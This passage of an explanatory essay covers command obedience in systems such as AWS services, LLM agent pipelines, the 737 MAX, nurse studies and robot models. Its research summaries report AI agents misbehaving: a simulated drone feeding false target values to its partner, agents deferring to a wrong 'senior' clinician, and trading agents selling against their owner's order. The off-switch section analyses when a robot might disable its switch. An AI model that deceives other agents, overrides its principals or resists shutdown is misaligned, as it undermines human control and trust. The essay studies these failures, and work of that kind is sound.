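AWS had seen a similar failure ten years earlier. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, DynamoDB's storage servers had to check regularly with a central service to confirm which data they held. In September 2015, a brief network fault made many of them send these requests at once. Their lists of data had grown so large that some responses missed the time limit. The affected servers took themselves out of service and kept retrying. The overload then caused healthy servers to fail their regular checks too, and errors reached about 55%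 of customer requests. Engineers could not add capacity to the central service until they had paused the storage servers' requests to it.

In the 2015 event, a storage server stopped serving customers when its permission lapsed. In 2025, a server without a lease kept running its existing virtual machines and only refused new ones. This was a much better fallback, though it did not speed up recovery. AWS said afterward that it would limit incoming work according to queue length, cap how much capacity failed health checks can remove, and test the lease-recovery process at scale.

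### Crashes, timeouts and repeated actions in LLM agents

If an orchestrator crashes, its subagents may finish their work with nowhere to send it. If the plan was saved, a replacement orchestrator can continue partway through. Laws and Nita-Rotaru suggest copying the plan and its progress to another agent, and having the agent that first received the task monitor the orchestrator.

One test of PANDA used questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages. It ran ten worker agents on GPT-5.4-mini and forced at least one to crash during every task. Three existing systems (Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents) completed none of the tasks, while PANDA completed all of them in each of its three layouts. A task counted as complete if the system gave any answer, right or wrong. When every agent could search all the pages, PANDA's answers scored 68 to 72 out of 100 for word overlap with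 the correct ones, compared with 74 to 79 in a separate run without crashes.

This is good evidence that replacing crashed agents works, but a crash in every task is a very harsh test for systems that can't replace an agent. The crashes also hit agents in general, so the result doesn't isolate recovery from a crashed orchestrator. Detection times varied widely. Magentic-One and AgentNet failed within about 5 to 16 seconds on average, whereas Internet of Agents took 100 seconds or more because it could not detect a crash until a subtask timed out.

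A handoff between agents can also stall without a crash. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five applications, including handoffs that timed out and replies that came about 15 seconds late. They then asked language models to diagnose the faults from the logs. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right fault type in 24.8% of the faulty runs. Late handoffs are hard to spot because the normal time varies so much. Delayed tools typically took 15 seconds longer, but delayed handoffs took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the matching normal run. A watchdog on such a handoff would need a very long deadline, or it would often time out while the agent was still working normally.

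When a reply never arrives, retrying and giving up are both risky. Suppose an agent asks an airline to book a seat, the airline books it, and the reply gets lost. The agent sees the same error it would see if the request had never arrived. It may buy a second seat if it retries, but if it gives up, it may report that the booking failed even though the customer has a ticket.

Some commands, which engineers call idempotent, are safe to repeat. "Set the valve to 40%" has the same result however many times it arrives, but "open the valve another 10%" opens it further each time. Engineers can often make other commands safe to repeat by attaching a unique label to each one, so that the receiver can detect and ignore repeats.

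In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built a layer between agents and their tools that uses such labels and also sorts actions by whether they can be undone. The layer lets a hotel booking go ahead immediately, with a cancellation ready in case a later step fails, but holds back a confirmation email until the whole group of actions is ready to become final.

The researchers tested Atomix on simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, counting a success only if the agent left no duplicates or half-finished changes. With faults in 30% of tool calls, Atomix succeeded in 57% of tasks, while six of the alternatives succeeded in 0% to 7%. Replaying the work from a saved checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, or one task fewer out of 30. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, and the researchers built simplified versions of the alternatives themselves.

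Lost replies did much more damage than duplicate deliveries. With faults in 10% of calls, agents with no protection succeeded in 73% of tasks when the faults were silent duplicates, but in only 30% when the tool acted but its reply was lost. The error message probably accounts for much of the difference, since it prompts the agent to retry or change its plan. Atomix scored 67% with duplicates and 63% with lost replies.

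Checkpoint replay did much worse with emails. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which the agent's work failed and an email should not have gone out. Agents with no protection sent all 500 emails, checkpoint replay sent 200, and Atomix sent none. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed custom code for each tool. Atomix depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 emails when the researchers deliberately mislabelled email as something it could undo.

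Duplicates can also occur when a controller wrongly declares a slow agent dead and appoints a replacement, because both may do the job. In one of its layouts, PANDA gives each reissued task a higher number, and agents stop the older chain of work when they detect it. Stopping the work can't recall an email the slow agent has already sent. An agent therefore has to check the number immediately before taking an action it can't undo, because an earlier check can go out of date, as it did for the slow Enactor at AWS.

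## When a wrong command is obeyed

A command can arrive promptly and intact and still be wrong. A component that carries out such a command in full acts on the controller's error. As the earlier model of one component showed, a fully obedient component is only as reliable as its controller, however good the component's own judgement is.

A component may obey a wrong command because it can't check it, because it trusts the controller's rank, or because it has no permission to refuse. These reasons often occur together, and experiments don't always separate them.

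### One sensor and a stabiliser

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The controller was software called MCAS, and the component it controlled was the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle pushes the aircraft's nose up or down.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose in steep manoeuvres. When the wing met the air at too high an angle (the angle of attack), MCAS turned the stabiliser to bring the nose down. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the crash. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the sensor that fed MCAS was faulty.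 The command then went as follows:

1. The left sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high.
2. The flight computer accepted the reading, so its process model was of an aircraft close to stalling.
3. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS commanded the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.
4. An electric motor turned the stabiliser as commanded.
5. The captain pressed a switch on his control column, which interrupted MCAS and turned the stabiliser back.
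6. About five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS found the reading still too high and sent the command again.

After more than 20 of these cycles, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. Small shortfalls add up quickly. If each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, the stabiliser is 4 degrees out of place after four cycles.

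The motor and the stabiliser worked correctly throughout. They could not compare the command with the aircraft's real attitude, so more reliable parts at the tail would not have helped. Only the crew could check the command, and they had to recognise the fault among several others. BAAA, an archive of air accidents, lists the warnings that the same false reading could set off, including a shaking control column and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

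Following US guidance, Boeing had expected pilots to respond within three seconds, and it had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had used the expected response to rate the hazard as "major", a grade below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The pilots also had no training for the fault. KNKT describes MCAS as undisclosed, and AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to its malfunctions.

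The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had much the same problem. They switched off the electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and reached their destination. But their entry in the defect log was incomplete, so mechanics did not fix the fault before the next crew took over. The final report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), so the stabiliser's response to a wrong command was one of several causes.

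Operators who know that a command is wrong may still be unable to reverse it. In March 2019, 157 people died in Ethiopia when a second 737 MAX crashed after another false reading from one sensor. That crew did switch off the motor, but they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand at the speed they were flying. Power to the motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing then changed the controller but not how the component responds to commands. MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and can't move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. Comparing the sensors catches many bad inputs, and the other two changes limit the damage from any it misses. Two sensors can't show which of them is wrong when they disagree, but doing nothing is a safe enough fallback for a function that an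 aircraft rarely needs.

### Two telephone orders

Unlike a motor, a nurse can doubt a command. *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling, Brotzman et al., 1966) tested whether nurses would act on their doubts. A man whom the nurse did not know telephoned the ward, gave a doctor's name and told her to give a patient 20 mg of Astroten, saying he would come and sign the order later. The researchers had invented the drug and left harmless capsules on the ward, with a label that gave 5 mg as the usual dose and 10 mg as the daily maximum. Hospital rules also forbade telephone orders and drugs not on the ward's approved list.

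Of the 22 nurses, 21 prepared the dose and set off to give it, and an observer stopped them before they reached the patient. The researchers had separately asked 12 qualified nurses and 21 students what they would do in this situation. Ten of the qualified nurses and all the students said they would refuse.

Of the 21 nurses who obeyed, eleven said afterwards that they had noticed the excessive dose and ten said they had not. This suggests two different failures with the same result. Ten nurses could have checked the dose but didn't, while eleven checked, found a problem and still deferred to the doctor.

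Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, also had a caller order an overdose by telephone, but they changed several parts of the design and got the opposite result.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Invented, so new to every nurse | Valium, which nurses knew well |
| Dose ordered | Twice the daily maximum on the label | About three times the usual dose |
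| Caller | A doctor the nurse did not know | The name of a real doctor on the staff |
| Contact with colleagues | Little or none | Free to consult |
| Prepared to give the dose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large, even with so few nurses. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 77% to nearly 100% for the 1966 study and from about 1% to 35% for the 1977 study.

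Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's dangers and can talk to their colleagues will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. A nurse who knows Valium can recognize an excessive dose without checking the label, and a colleague who agrees with her makes it easier to refuse. But because the study introduced a familiar drug and the chance to consult colleagues at the same time, it can't show how much each contributed. Eleven years had also passed since the earlier study, and Rank and Jacobson thought that nurses had become more willing to challenge doctors, partly from fear of lawsuits. Using a familiar doctor's name may have made the nurses more likely to obey, since they should be more inclined to trust a doctor they know.

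The studies estimate the model's b, the rate of obedience to wrong commands, at 0.95 and 0.11. Neither estimates a, the rate of obedience to right commands, because neither included a correct order for comparison. A ward where nurses query every order would also score well on Rank and Jacobson's test, but its patients would get their medicine late. The 0.11 figure probably reflects selective compliance, since hospitals keep running, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

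### A robot and a captain

People also follow controllers with no rank. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led volunteers to a meeting room. For about half of them, it made obvious mistakes on the way, entering the wrong room and circling there. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", pointed towards a door at the back of the building, away from the marked exit the volunteers had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier.

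The command was less clearly wrong than an overdose. The back door was a plausible way out, and a person might reasonably suppose that an emergency robot knew where the fire was. In a small follow-up with more obviously bad guidance, the robot pointed six other volunteers towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Two followed its directions, two waited beside it, and only two did what was clearly best and left by the door they knew. So most didn't obey when they could see that the guidance was bad. Some of the volunteers may also have guessed that the fire was staged, and so seen little risk in obeying.

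On an airliner, the captain is the controller, and a trained first officer's job includes catching the captain's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994), in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990*, examined 37 accidents and counted 302 crew errors. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and they occurred in 31 of the accidents (84%). In many cases, the captain made a bad decision, such as continuing a poor approach, and the first officer said nothing or hinted at the problem without insisting.

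The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. With an even split, a flight was over four times as likely to end in one of these accidents when the captain was flying. A captain who is flying both makes the decisions and handles the aircraft, so any correction has to come from a junior colleague. The ratio probably overstates the effect of rank, because captains tend to take the more difficult flights. In the accidents for which the board had records, 73% of crews were on their first day together, which may also have made first officers reluctant to speak up.

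Like the collections of failed agent runs, the board's sample of accidents leaves out most cases in which a challenge worked. It shows that first officers commonly fail to challenge wrong decisions on accident flights, but not how often they fail to do so overall.

### Rank among LLM agents

LLM agents can react just as strongly to a label. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical experiment in which five agents handled a patient's case in turn. The first added risk scores, and the second applied current guidelines and recommended the correct treatment, Plan A. The third played a strongly biased senior clinician who preferred the wrong treatment, Plan B. The fourth checked the case for allergies, dangerous interactions and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

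Only the prompts for the fourth and fifth agents changed. When the prompts didn't mention the senior clinician's status, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When they described the clinician as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

In one reported case, a 58-year-old man had severe pneumonia. Guidelines called for a combination of antibiotics, but the senior clinician wanted ciprofloxacin alone. Without the label, the fifth agent objected that 15% of local bacteria resisted that class of drug and that the guidelines called for broader coverage. With the label, it recommended ciprofloxacin alone and reported very high confidence. It justified the choice by citing "my clinical gestalt" and "my experience", although the experience belonged to the clinician's role. This looks more like absorbing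 the previous agent's text than weighing a senior colleague's opinion and deferring to it.

Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 70%. The auditor was also told not to add its own clinical reasoning, which gave it little permission to object. But it had sided with Plan A under the same instructions when the label was absent, so the restriction alone can't explain the change.

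In another experiment, one simulated drone saw a whole map and told a second drone, which had no other source of information, what each target was worth. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. The informed drone gave false values in 72 of 128 reports. In one round it described a target worth 2 points as worthless and another worth 1 point as worth 2. The second drone chose the 1-point target, and the first took the 2-point one. More independence would not have helped the second drone, because it had no way to check the values.

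In another test, a user explicitly ordered a group of trading agents to put 90% of his money into one company, buy more if the price fell by over 10%, and never sell. News of an accounting scandal then broke, and the shares fell from $100 to $55 before the exchange stopped trading. In six runs, the agents followed the order to the end twice and sold promptly once. In the other three, they compromised by selling late, holding, or buying less than the order required.

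These runs are harder to score than the clinical ones. In the run that Huang and colleagues count as free of risk, the agents sold shares that their owner had expressly told them to keep. He had foreseen a fall in price, though perhaps not fraud. Asking him would have avoided both disobeying him and obeying a wrong command. Rules for choosing between asking, refusing and obeying are a separate subject.

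Agents may also ask fewer questions when they have a fixed role. The same researchers sent GPT-4o four requests that were ambiguous or contained a false assumption, and by their count the model, working alone, sought clarification or corrected the mistake each time. Given a request to see the remains of the "Colossus of Apollo" in Rhode Island, it explained that the statue had stood on the Greek island of Rhodes. In a travel-planning system, a planner agent put the Colossus on the itinerary as a visit to a local museum, and a booking agent confirmed the tickets. The booking agent's command was clear, so it had no reason to check for the planner's mistake. Errors of this kind matter most near the top of a system. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planner and executor agents, found that attacks on the planner misled the whole system more effectively than attacks on the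 executor.

### What a role label changes

The clinical experiment shows that a label can change an outcome, but it doesn't show how. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, examined the process by having two agents discuss over 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine authority roles, such as judge, supervisor or expert. After several turns, the researchers compared the public agent's choice with the choice the authority had made after first speaking.

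The public agent's agreement with the authority agents usually rose. With DeepSeek R1, on one set of 80 comparisons, the public agent agreed with the "Expert" in 82.5% of cases before the expert had spoken and in 95% by the end. With GPT-4o, agreement rose from 70% to 76.3%. When the GPT-4o agents with authority roles declined to take a side, as they often did, the public agent did not move towards them.

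Two agents who talk tend to converge even without an authority label, so Choi and colleagues ran a control. They took conversations between two public agents, kept every word, and changed only the second agent's label. With GPT-4o, two public agents agreed in 91.3% of the 80 cases at the start and 97.5% at the end. When one of them had an authority label, final agreement was never above 76.3%. The authority labels therefore reduced agreement, mainly because the agent with the label stopped going along with the other one. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works because one agent stands firm while the other stays flexible. The control supports the claim about standing firm better than the claim about flexibility.

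They also report that roles based on expertise or respect have more influence than those based on formal position, as psychologists have found in people. Their figures support this only for GPT-4o. On the same 80 cases, its agreement rose between the first and fourth turns by an average of about 2 points for the formal roles and 8 points for the others. For DeepSeek R1 there was no real difference, with average rises of 10.4 points for formal roles, 11.7 for respected ones and 10.4 for experts.

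Choi and colleagues deliberately chose discussions with no correct answer, so that agreement would not simply reflect agents finding the truth. Their experiment therefore measures influence and can't show whether agents follow a mistaken authority. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents unequal jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and had one agent make an unsafe request, drawn from a list, that the other ought to refuse.

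| Model | Complied when the junior agent asked | Complied when the senior agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Seniority raised compliance in all six models by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 29% to 61%, but the models still refused senior agents about nine times in ten. A language model judged whether each reply complied, and human checkers agreed with it only about four times in five. Errors at that rate could hide or exaggerate a gap of 2 points, although noise alone is unlikely to explain an increase in all six models. The evidence that larger models are less swayed by rank is weaker, because Vijjini and colleagues give two different figures for some of the same models.

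In the clinical pipeline, by contrast, compliance went from none to total. This may be partly because the wrong command was of a different kind. Developers train models to refuse requests that look dangerous, as those on the unsafe list often do, but ciprofloxacin for pneumonia looks like ordinary medicine. It falls within what Tomašev and colleagues call the zone of indifference, where no hard rule applies, and a few words about experience were enough to change the outcome. This remains a guess because the two experiments used different tasks and roles, but it implies that a low score on a test of harmful requests does little to predict how an agent will treat a plausible mistake.

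### A shared outcome or a shared cause

A nurse who refuses a doctor's order may face a reprimand, and a first officer has to go on working with the captain. An LLM agent has neither reason to defer, but it could still have learned to do so from its training text, in which juniors often give way to seniors, or from later training that rewards it for following instructions.

Vijjini and colleagues tried to separate these sources by comparing versions of two models from different stages of training. The effect of rank on compliance didn't differ significantly between a version trained on example answers and one trained further on people's preferences. They infer that the effect comes mainly from the initial training on text and from the conversation itself. However, the earlier version had already been trained to follow instructions, so ruling out that training as the cause would require testing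 a version without it.

If deference had the same cause in people and in agents, the same changes should weaken it in both. Knowledge seems to have helped the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's 1977 study, but it does not always prevent deference in people or agents. The agents in the clinical pipeline yielded even though they had the correct plan and the guidelines, and eleven nurses in the 1966 study noticed the overdose and went ahead. The 1977 nurses had another advantage, a chance to consult colleagues before acting. No experiment has given LLM agents that chance, and agents that copy one another might not benefit from it.

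Instructions also give mixed results. When Vijjini and colleagues described the effect of rank to GPT-5 and told it not to show that effect, it complied with fewer than 0.5% of unsafe requests, regardless of the requester's rank. With the same instruction, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 5.3% of unsafe requests from junior requesters and 6.8% from senior ones. In the clinical pipeline, the warning that authorities can be wrong had no effect. The evidence so far supports a shared outcome in people and agents, and gives some reason to suspect a shared origin in human writing, but no experiment has given both the same task.

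Airlines and hospitals train junior staff to speak up because they can't hide from a nurse that the caller is a doctor. The designer of an agent pipeline can leave rank out of the message, and that change alone reduced the number of wrong treatment plans from ten to none. Any harm from omitting rank would appear when the senior agent is right and the others are wrong, which Huang and colleagues did not test.

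## When a component should refuse or override a command

Refusing every doubtful order would have stopped the eleven nurses who noticed the overdose in the 1966 study, but it would also delay medicine that patients need. A component that can refuse commands therefore needs a threshold for how likely a command is to be wrong before it refuses.

### Learning what the controller wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot whose owner sometimes gives the wrong order. In each round she orders an action, and the robot takes either that action or a different one. Its goal is to get her what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the robot has to infer it from her orders.

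Each action has features, such as how long it takes and what it costs. The owner puts a weight on each feature, and an action's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. She orders an action with probability proportional to exp(value/β), where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and if it is very large, she orders almost at random. In between, she often orders a good action when a slightly better one is available, but seldom orders a terrible one.

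A robot could sometimes serve its owner better by overriding her order. Suppose she always wants the same kind of coffee, regular or decaf, and orders the right kind 80% of the time. She orders regular four times and then decaf. The probability of that sequence is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 if she wants regular and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 if she wants decaf. The first number is 64 times the second, so a robot with no earlier reason to favour either kind should be about 98% sure that she wants regular, and should bring it despite her latest order. A robot that always obeys would bring the right coffee 80% of the time.

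Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this. A robot that makes the best use of its owner's past orders never does worse, on average, than a blindly obedient one, and the two behave identically only if the owner never errs. As the robot learns, it comes to follow every right order and no wrong ones, which means a = 1 and b = 0 in the earlier formula for one component. If the owner is error-prone, the robot eventually gains more over blind obedience, but it learns more slowly because her orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

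The proof assumes that the robot's model can represent her actual preferences. Suppose she wants regular coffee in the morning and decaf at night, and she gave the fifth order at ten in the evening. If the model leaves out the time of day, the robot will be 98% confident that her correct order was a mistake.

In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed too much, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the full advantage over blind obedience. A designer who isn't sure what the owner cares about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

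Milli and colleagues also describe a way for a robot to check its own model. The robot estimates which weights make its owner's orders most likely. After a single order, a robot using this estimate will obey if the order is the best action under at least one set of weights, which is nearly always the case if the model is complete. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one calculates whether it would have obeyed had that order been its first. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, and it stays obedient. In the simulations, this check raised the reward of robots with missing features and did not lower the reward of the others.

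"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but for now make them err towards obedience. This seems sensible, though the evidence comes from proofs and simulations in which the owner's mistakes are random. People also make the same mistake repeatedly. If a doctor always misremembers the dose of a drug in the same way, a robot that learns from her orders will learn the wrong dose and become more confident in it with each order.

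### Leaving the off switch alone

A robot might have a reason to resist a command to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that has a plan but doesn't know whether the plan is good for the person it serves. The robot can act at once and bypass her, propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

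If the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. She lets good plans go ahead and stops bad ones, so the robot, whose goal is her benefit, has no reason to disable the switch. If she makes mistakes, waiting has a drawback, because she will stop some good plans and allow some bad ones.

For a small example, suppose a good plan is worth +10 to her and a bad one −20. The plan is good with probability p, and she makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. The average values are

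- acting at once: 10p − 20(1−p)
- waiting: 10p(1−e) − 20(1−p)e

When acting is worth more than switching off, waiting is the best choice if e is below 20(1−p) / [10p + 20(1−p)].

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, e = 5% | Value of waiting, e = 20% | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
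| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 2.0% |

A robot that is 80% sure its plan is good should defer even to a rather unreliable person. At 99%, it should defer only to someone who almost never makes mistakes, because most interruptions from anyone less reliable would stop a good plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving.

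In their own model, the person doesn't err at a fixed rate but, like Milli and colleagues' robot owner, mostly when little is at stake. So when a bad plan would be a disaster, waiting is safer than it appears in the table.

Designers can't make a robot safe just by making it very uncertain. A robot that is too uncertain loses its ability to pick out plans worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

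A robot can lose value by being either overconfident or underconfident in its plans. Suppose it can act at once or wait for a person who errs 20% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure of a plan but such plans are good only 80% of the time, it acts at once and averages 4.0, when waiting would have averaged 5.6. If it is 80% sure but such plans are good 99% of the time, it waits and averages 7.9, when acting would have averaged 9.7. The two losses are similar, so these averages give a robot no reason to err towards deference. The case for deference depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. The overconfident robot carries out a harmful plan 20% of the time, compared with 4% if it had waited, and the penalty of −20 for a harmful plan may be far too small if nobody could undo the harm.

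The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information about its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide whether to go ahead.

### Resistance that improves the orders

A reluctant component can also change which commands the controller gives. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) studies this in a two-person hierarchy, where a decision maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out. Each has a favourite project. The decision maker has evidence about which project is right, and the implementer may have none.

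Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's working paper *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2005) has a simple version of the model. There are two projects, each equally likely to be the right one. A project succeeds only if it is the right one and the implementer works hard. He can hold back unobserved, which Landier and colleagues call "passive resistance". He works hard if his chance of success, multiplied by what success is worth to him, outweighs the effort.

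Some invented numbers show how this disciplines the decision maker. Her evidence is right 60% of the time, and today it favours the project she likes less. Success is worth 10 to her with her favourite project and 8 with the other. If the implementer trusts the order, he works hard with probability 0.9 on a project he likes and 0.5 on one he doesn't. Her expected benefit is

| Implementer | She follows the evidence | She orders her favourite |
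|---|---|---|
| Shares her taste | 0.6 × 0.5 × 8 = 2.4 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6 |
| Equally likely to prefer either project | 0.6 × 0.7 × 8 = 3.4 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.8 |

A decision-maker ignores the evidence when she knows the implementer shares her taste, because he will work hard on the project they both like. When she is unsure of his taste, she can't count on that effort. With these numbers, she follows the evidence as long as the chance that he shares her taste is below about 66%.

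Dissent also makes her orders more believable. If the implementer knows that she always orders her favourite, he learns nothing from the order and expects it to be right only half the time. Suppose his willingness to work falls in proportion, from 0.9 to 0.75. The like-minded pair then succeeds 37.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.75), compared with 42% (0.6 × 0.7) for the mixed pair.

Dissent has a drawback, because people work less hard on projects they dislike. If a decision maker's evidence were right only 52% of the time and she always followed it, she would succeed about 32% of the time, which is worse than the like-minded pair. Landier and colleagues find that dissent is most useful when the decision maker knows much more than the implementer. For dissent to help, she also has to expect the resistance and lose something if the project fails. The simple version of their model assumes that she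 can't reverse an order, which prevents her and the implementer from bargaining over the choice.

The implementer in this model has no better judgement than his boss, but he can improve the system even if he can't tell right commands from wrong ones, because the prospect of resistance makes the boss's commands more reliable. In the earlier formula for one component, indiscriminate refusal by such an implementer would not have helped.

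The evidence is thin. Landier and colleagues report that companies perform better when more of their senior executives joined before the chief executive did, a rough measure of independence. They acknowledge that this doesn't test the theory, since such executives may simply be more willing to warn the board about misconduct. An orchestrator would have no comparable reason to be careful with an LLM subagent that accepts nearly any plausible command.

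### What people do with imperfect aids

An aid that warns air traffic controllers of a possible collision issues something close to a command, though they are free to ignore it. People sometimes follow bad aids and neglect good ones, so this freedom doesn't always prevent a bad aid from doing harm.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized studies to find how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. The synthesis covered 35 comparisons from 16 studies, according to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison from −2 to 2 by whether the aid had significantly hurt or helped, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability (the share of all events it classified correctly). The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence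 interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter method. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison, added three others, and measured how large each effect was instead of whether it was significant. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossing point of 65%, close to the original. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which includes reliabilities below 50%, where an aid is wrong more often than right.

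Only two of the twelve studies had any results where an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without them, there would be no crossing point to estimate. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence for a general threshold, although the finding that more reliable aids tend to help more is better supported.

A reliability figure also doesn't show which kind of error an aid makes. In one of those two studies, students on a flight task worked with aids that were each right 60% of the time. One aid caught every event but raised many false alarms, and lowered performance on two measures by more than two standard deviations. The other missed 80% of events and never raised a false alarm. Its effects were −1.0 and +0.4 standard deviations, neither statistically significant. A false alarm interrupts whatever else a person is doing, which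 may explain the difference. Across all the studies, though, Rein and colleagues found no dependable relationship between false-alarm rates and performance.

Measured reliability depends on which non-events an analyst counts. Rein and colleagues wanted a standard for Conflict Probe, software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. It scored above 65% if they counted as successes all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below 65% if they did not.

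People also ignore aids they ought to follow. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that gave its own answer and how certain it was. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias towards either answer. The human-aid teams performed nearly as badly as predicted by the least efficient models of how a person and an aid could combine their judgements. They also combined information less efficiently than pairs of people did. People may therefore use an aid poorly even when it meets a reliability threshold.

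### Whether an AI manager's authority helps

Many multi-agent systems have a manager agent that can send work back. In phase two of Project Vend, for example, Anthropic had an AI chief executive supervise an AI shopkeeper. A manager's contribution is hard to judge in a working business because the customers, stock and software can all change at the same time.

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, ran a more controlled test. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports on 43 laptops from product listings and customer reviews. Two teams with the same models in the same roles reported on each laptop. In one team, the manager could reject work and order up to two revisions, while in the other, "flat" team, the manager could only comment.

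Five language models then scored the reports on scales from 1 to 5. The flat teams scored higher on usefulness, 4.72 to 4.62, and about 0.09 points higher on clarity. The difference in usefulness remained when the researchers removed any one judge, but the difference in clarity was less robust. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written each one. Excluding one tie, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would produce. The teams with an authoritative manager used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes, than the flat teams.

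Before any revision, the two kinds of team wrote in much the same way. After an order to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of its draft and added about two hedging words, such as "may" or "could", per thousand words. Agachan and colleagues interpret this as compliance without reconsideration, because the writer softened its claims but left its analysis unchanged. Some of the hedges may have been justified, since counting them doesn't show whether the writer was honestly uncertain or evasive.

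The paper attributes the harm to the manager's use of its authority, but the experiment can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of revision. The flat team's work ended after the critic's review, so its writer never revised anything. Adding a team whose writer could read the same criticism and reject it would show whether freedom to refuse matters. The manager with authority also read all the work so far, while the flat team's manager read only the latest piece.

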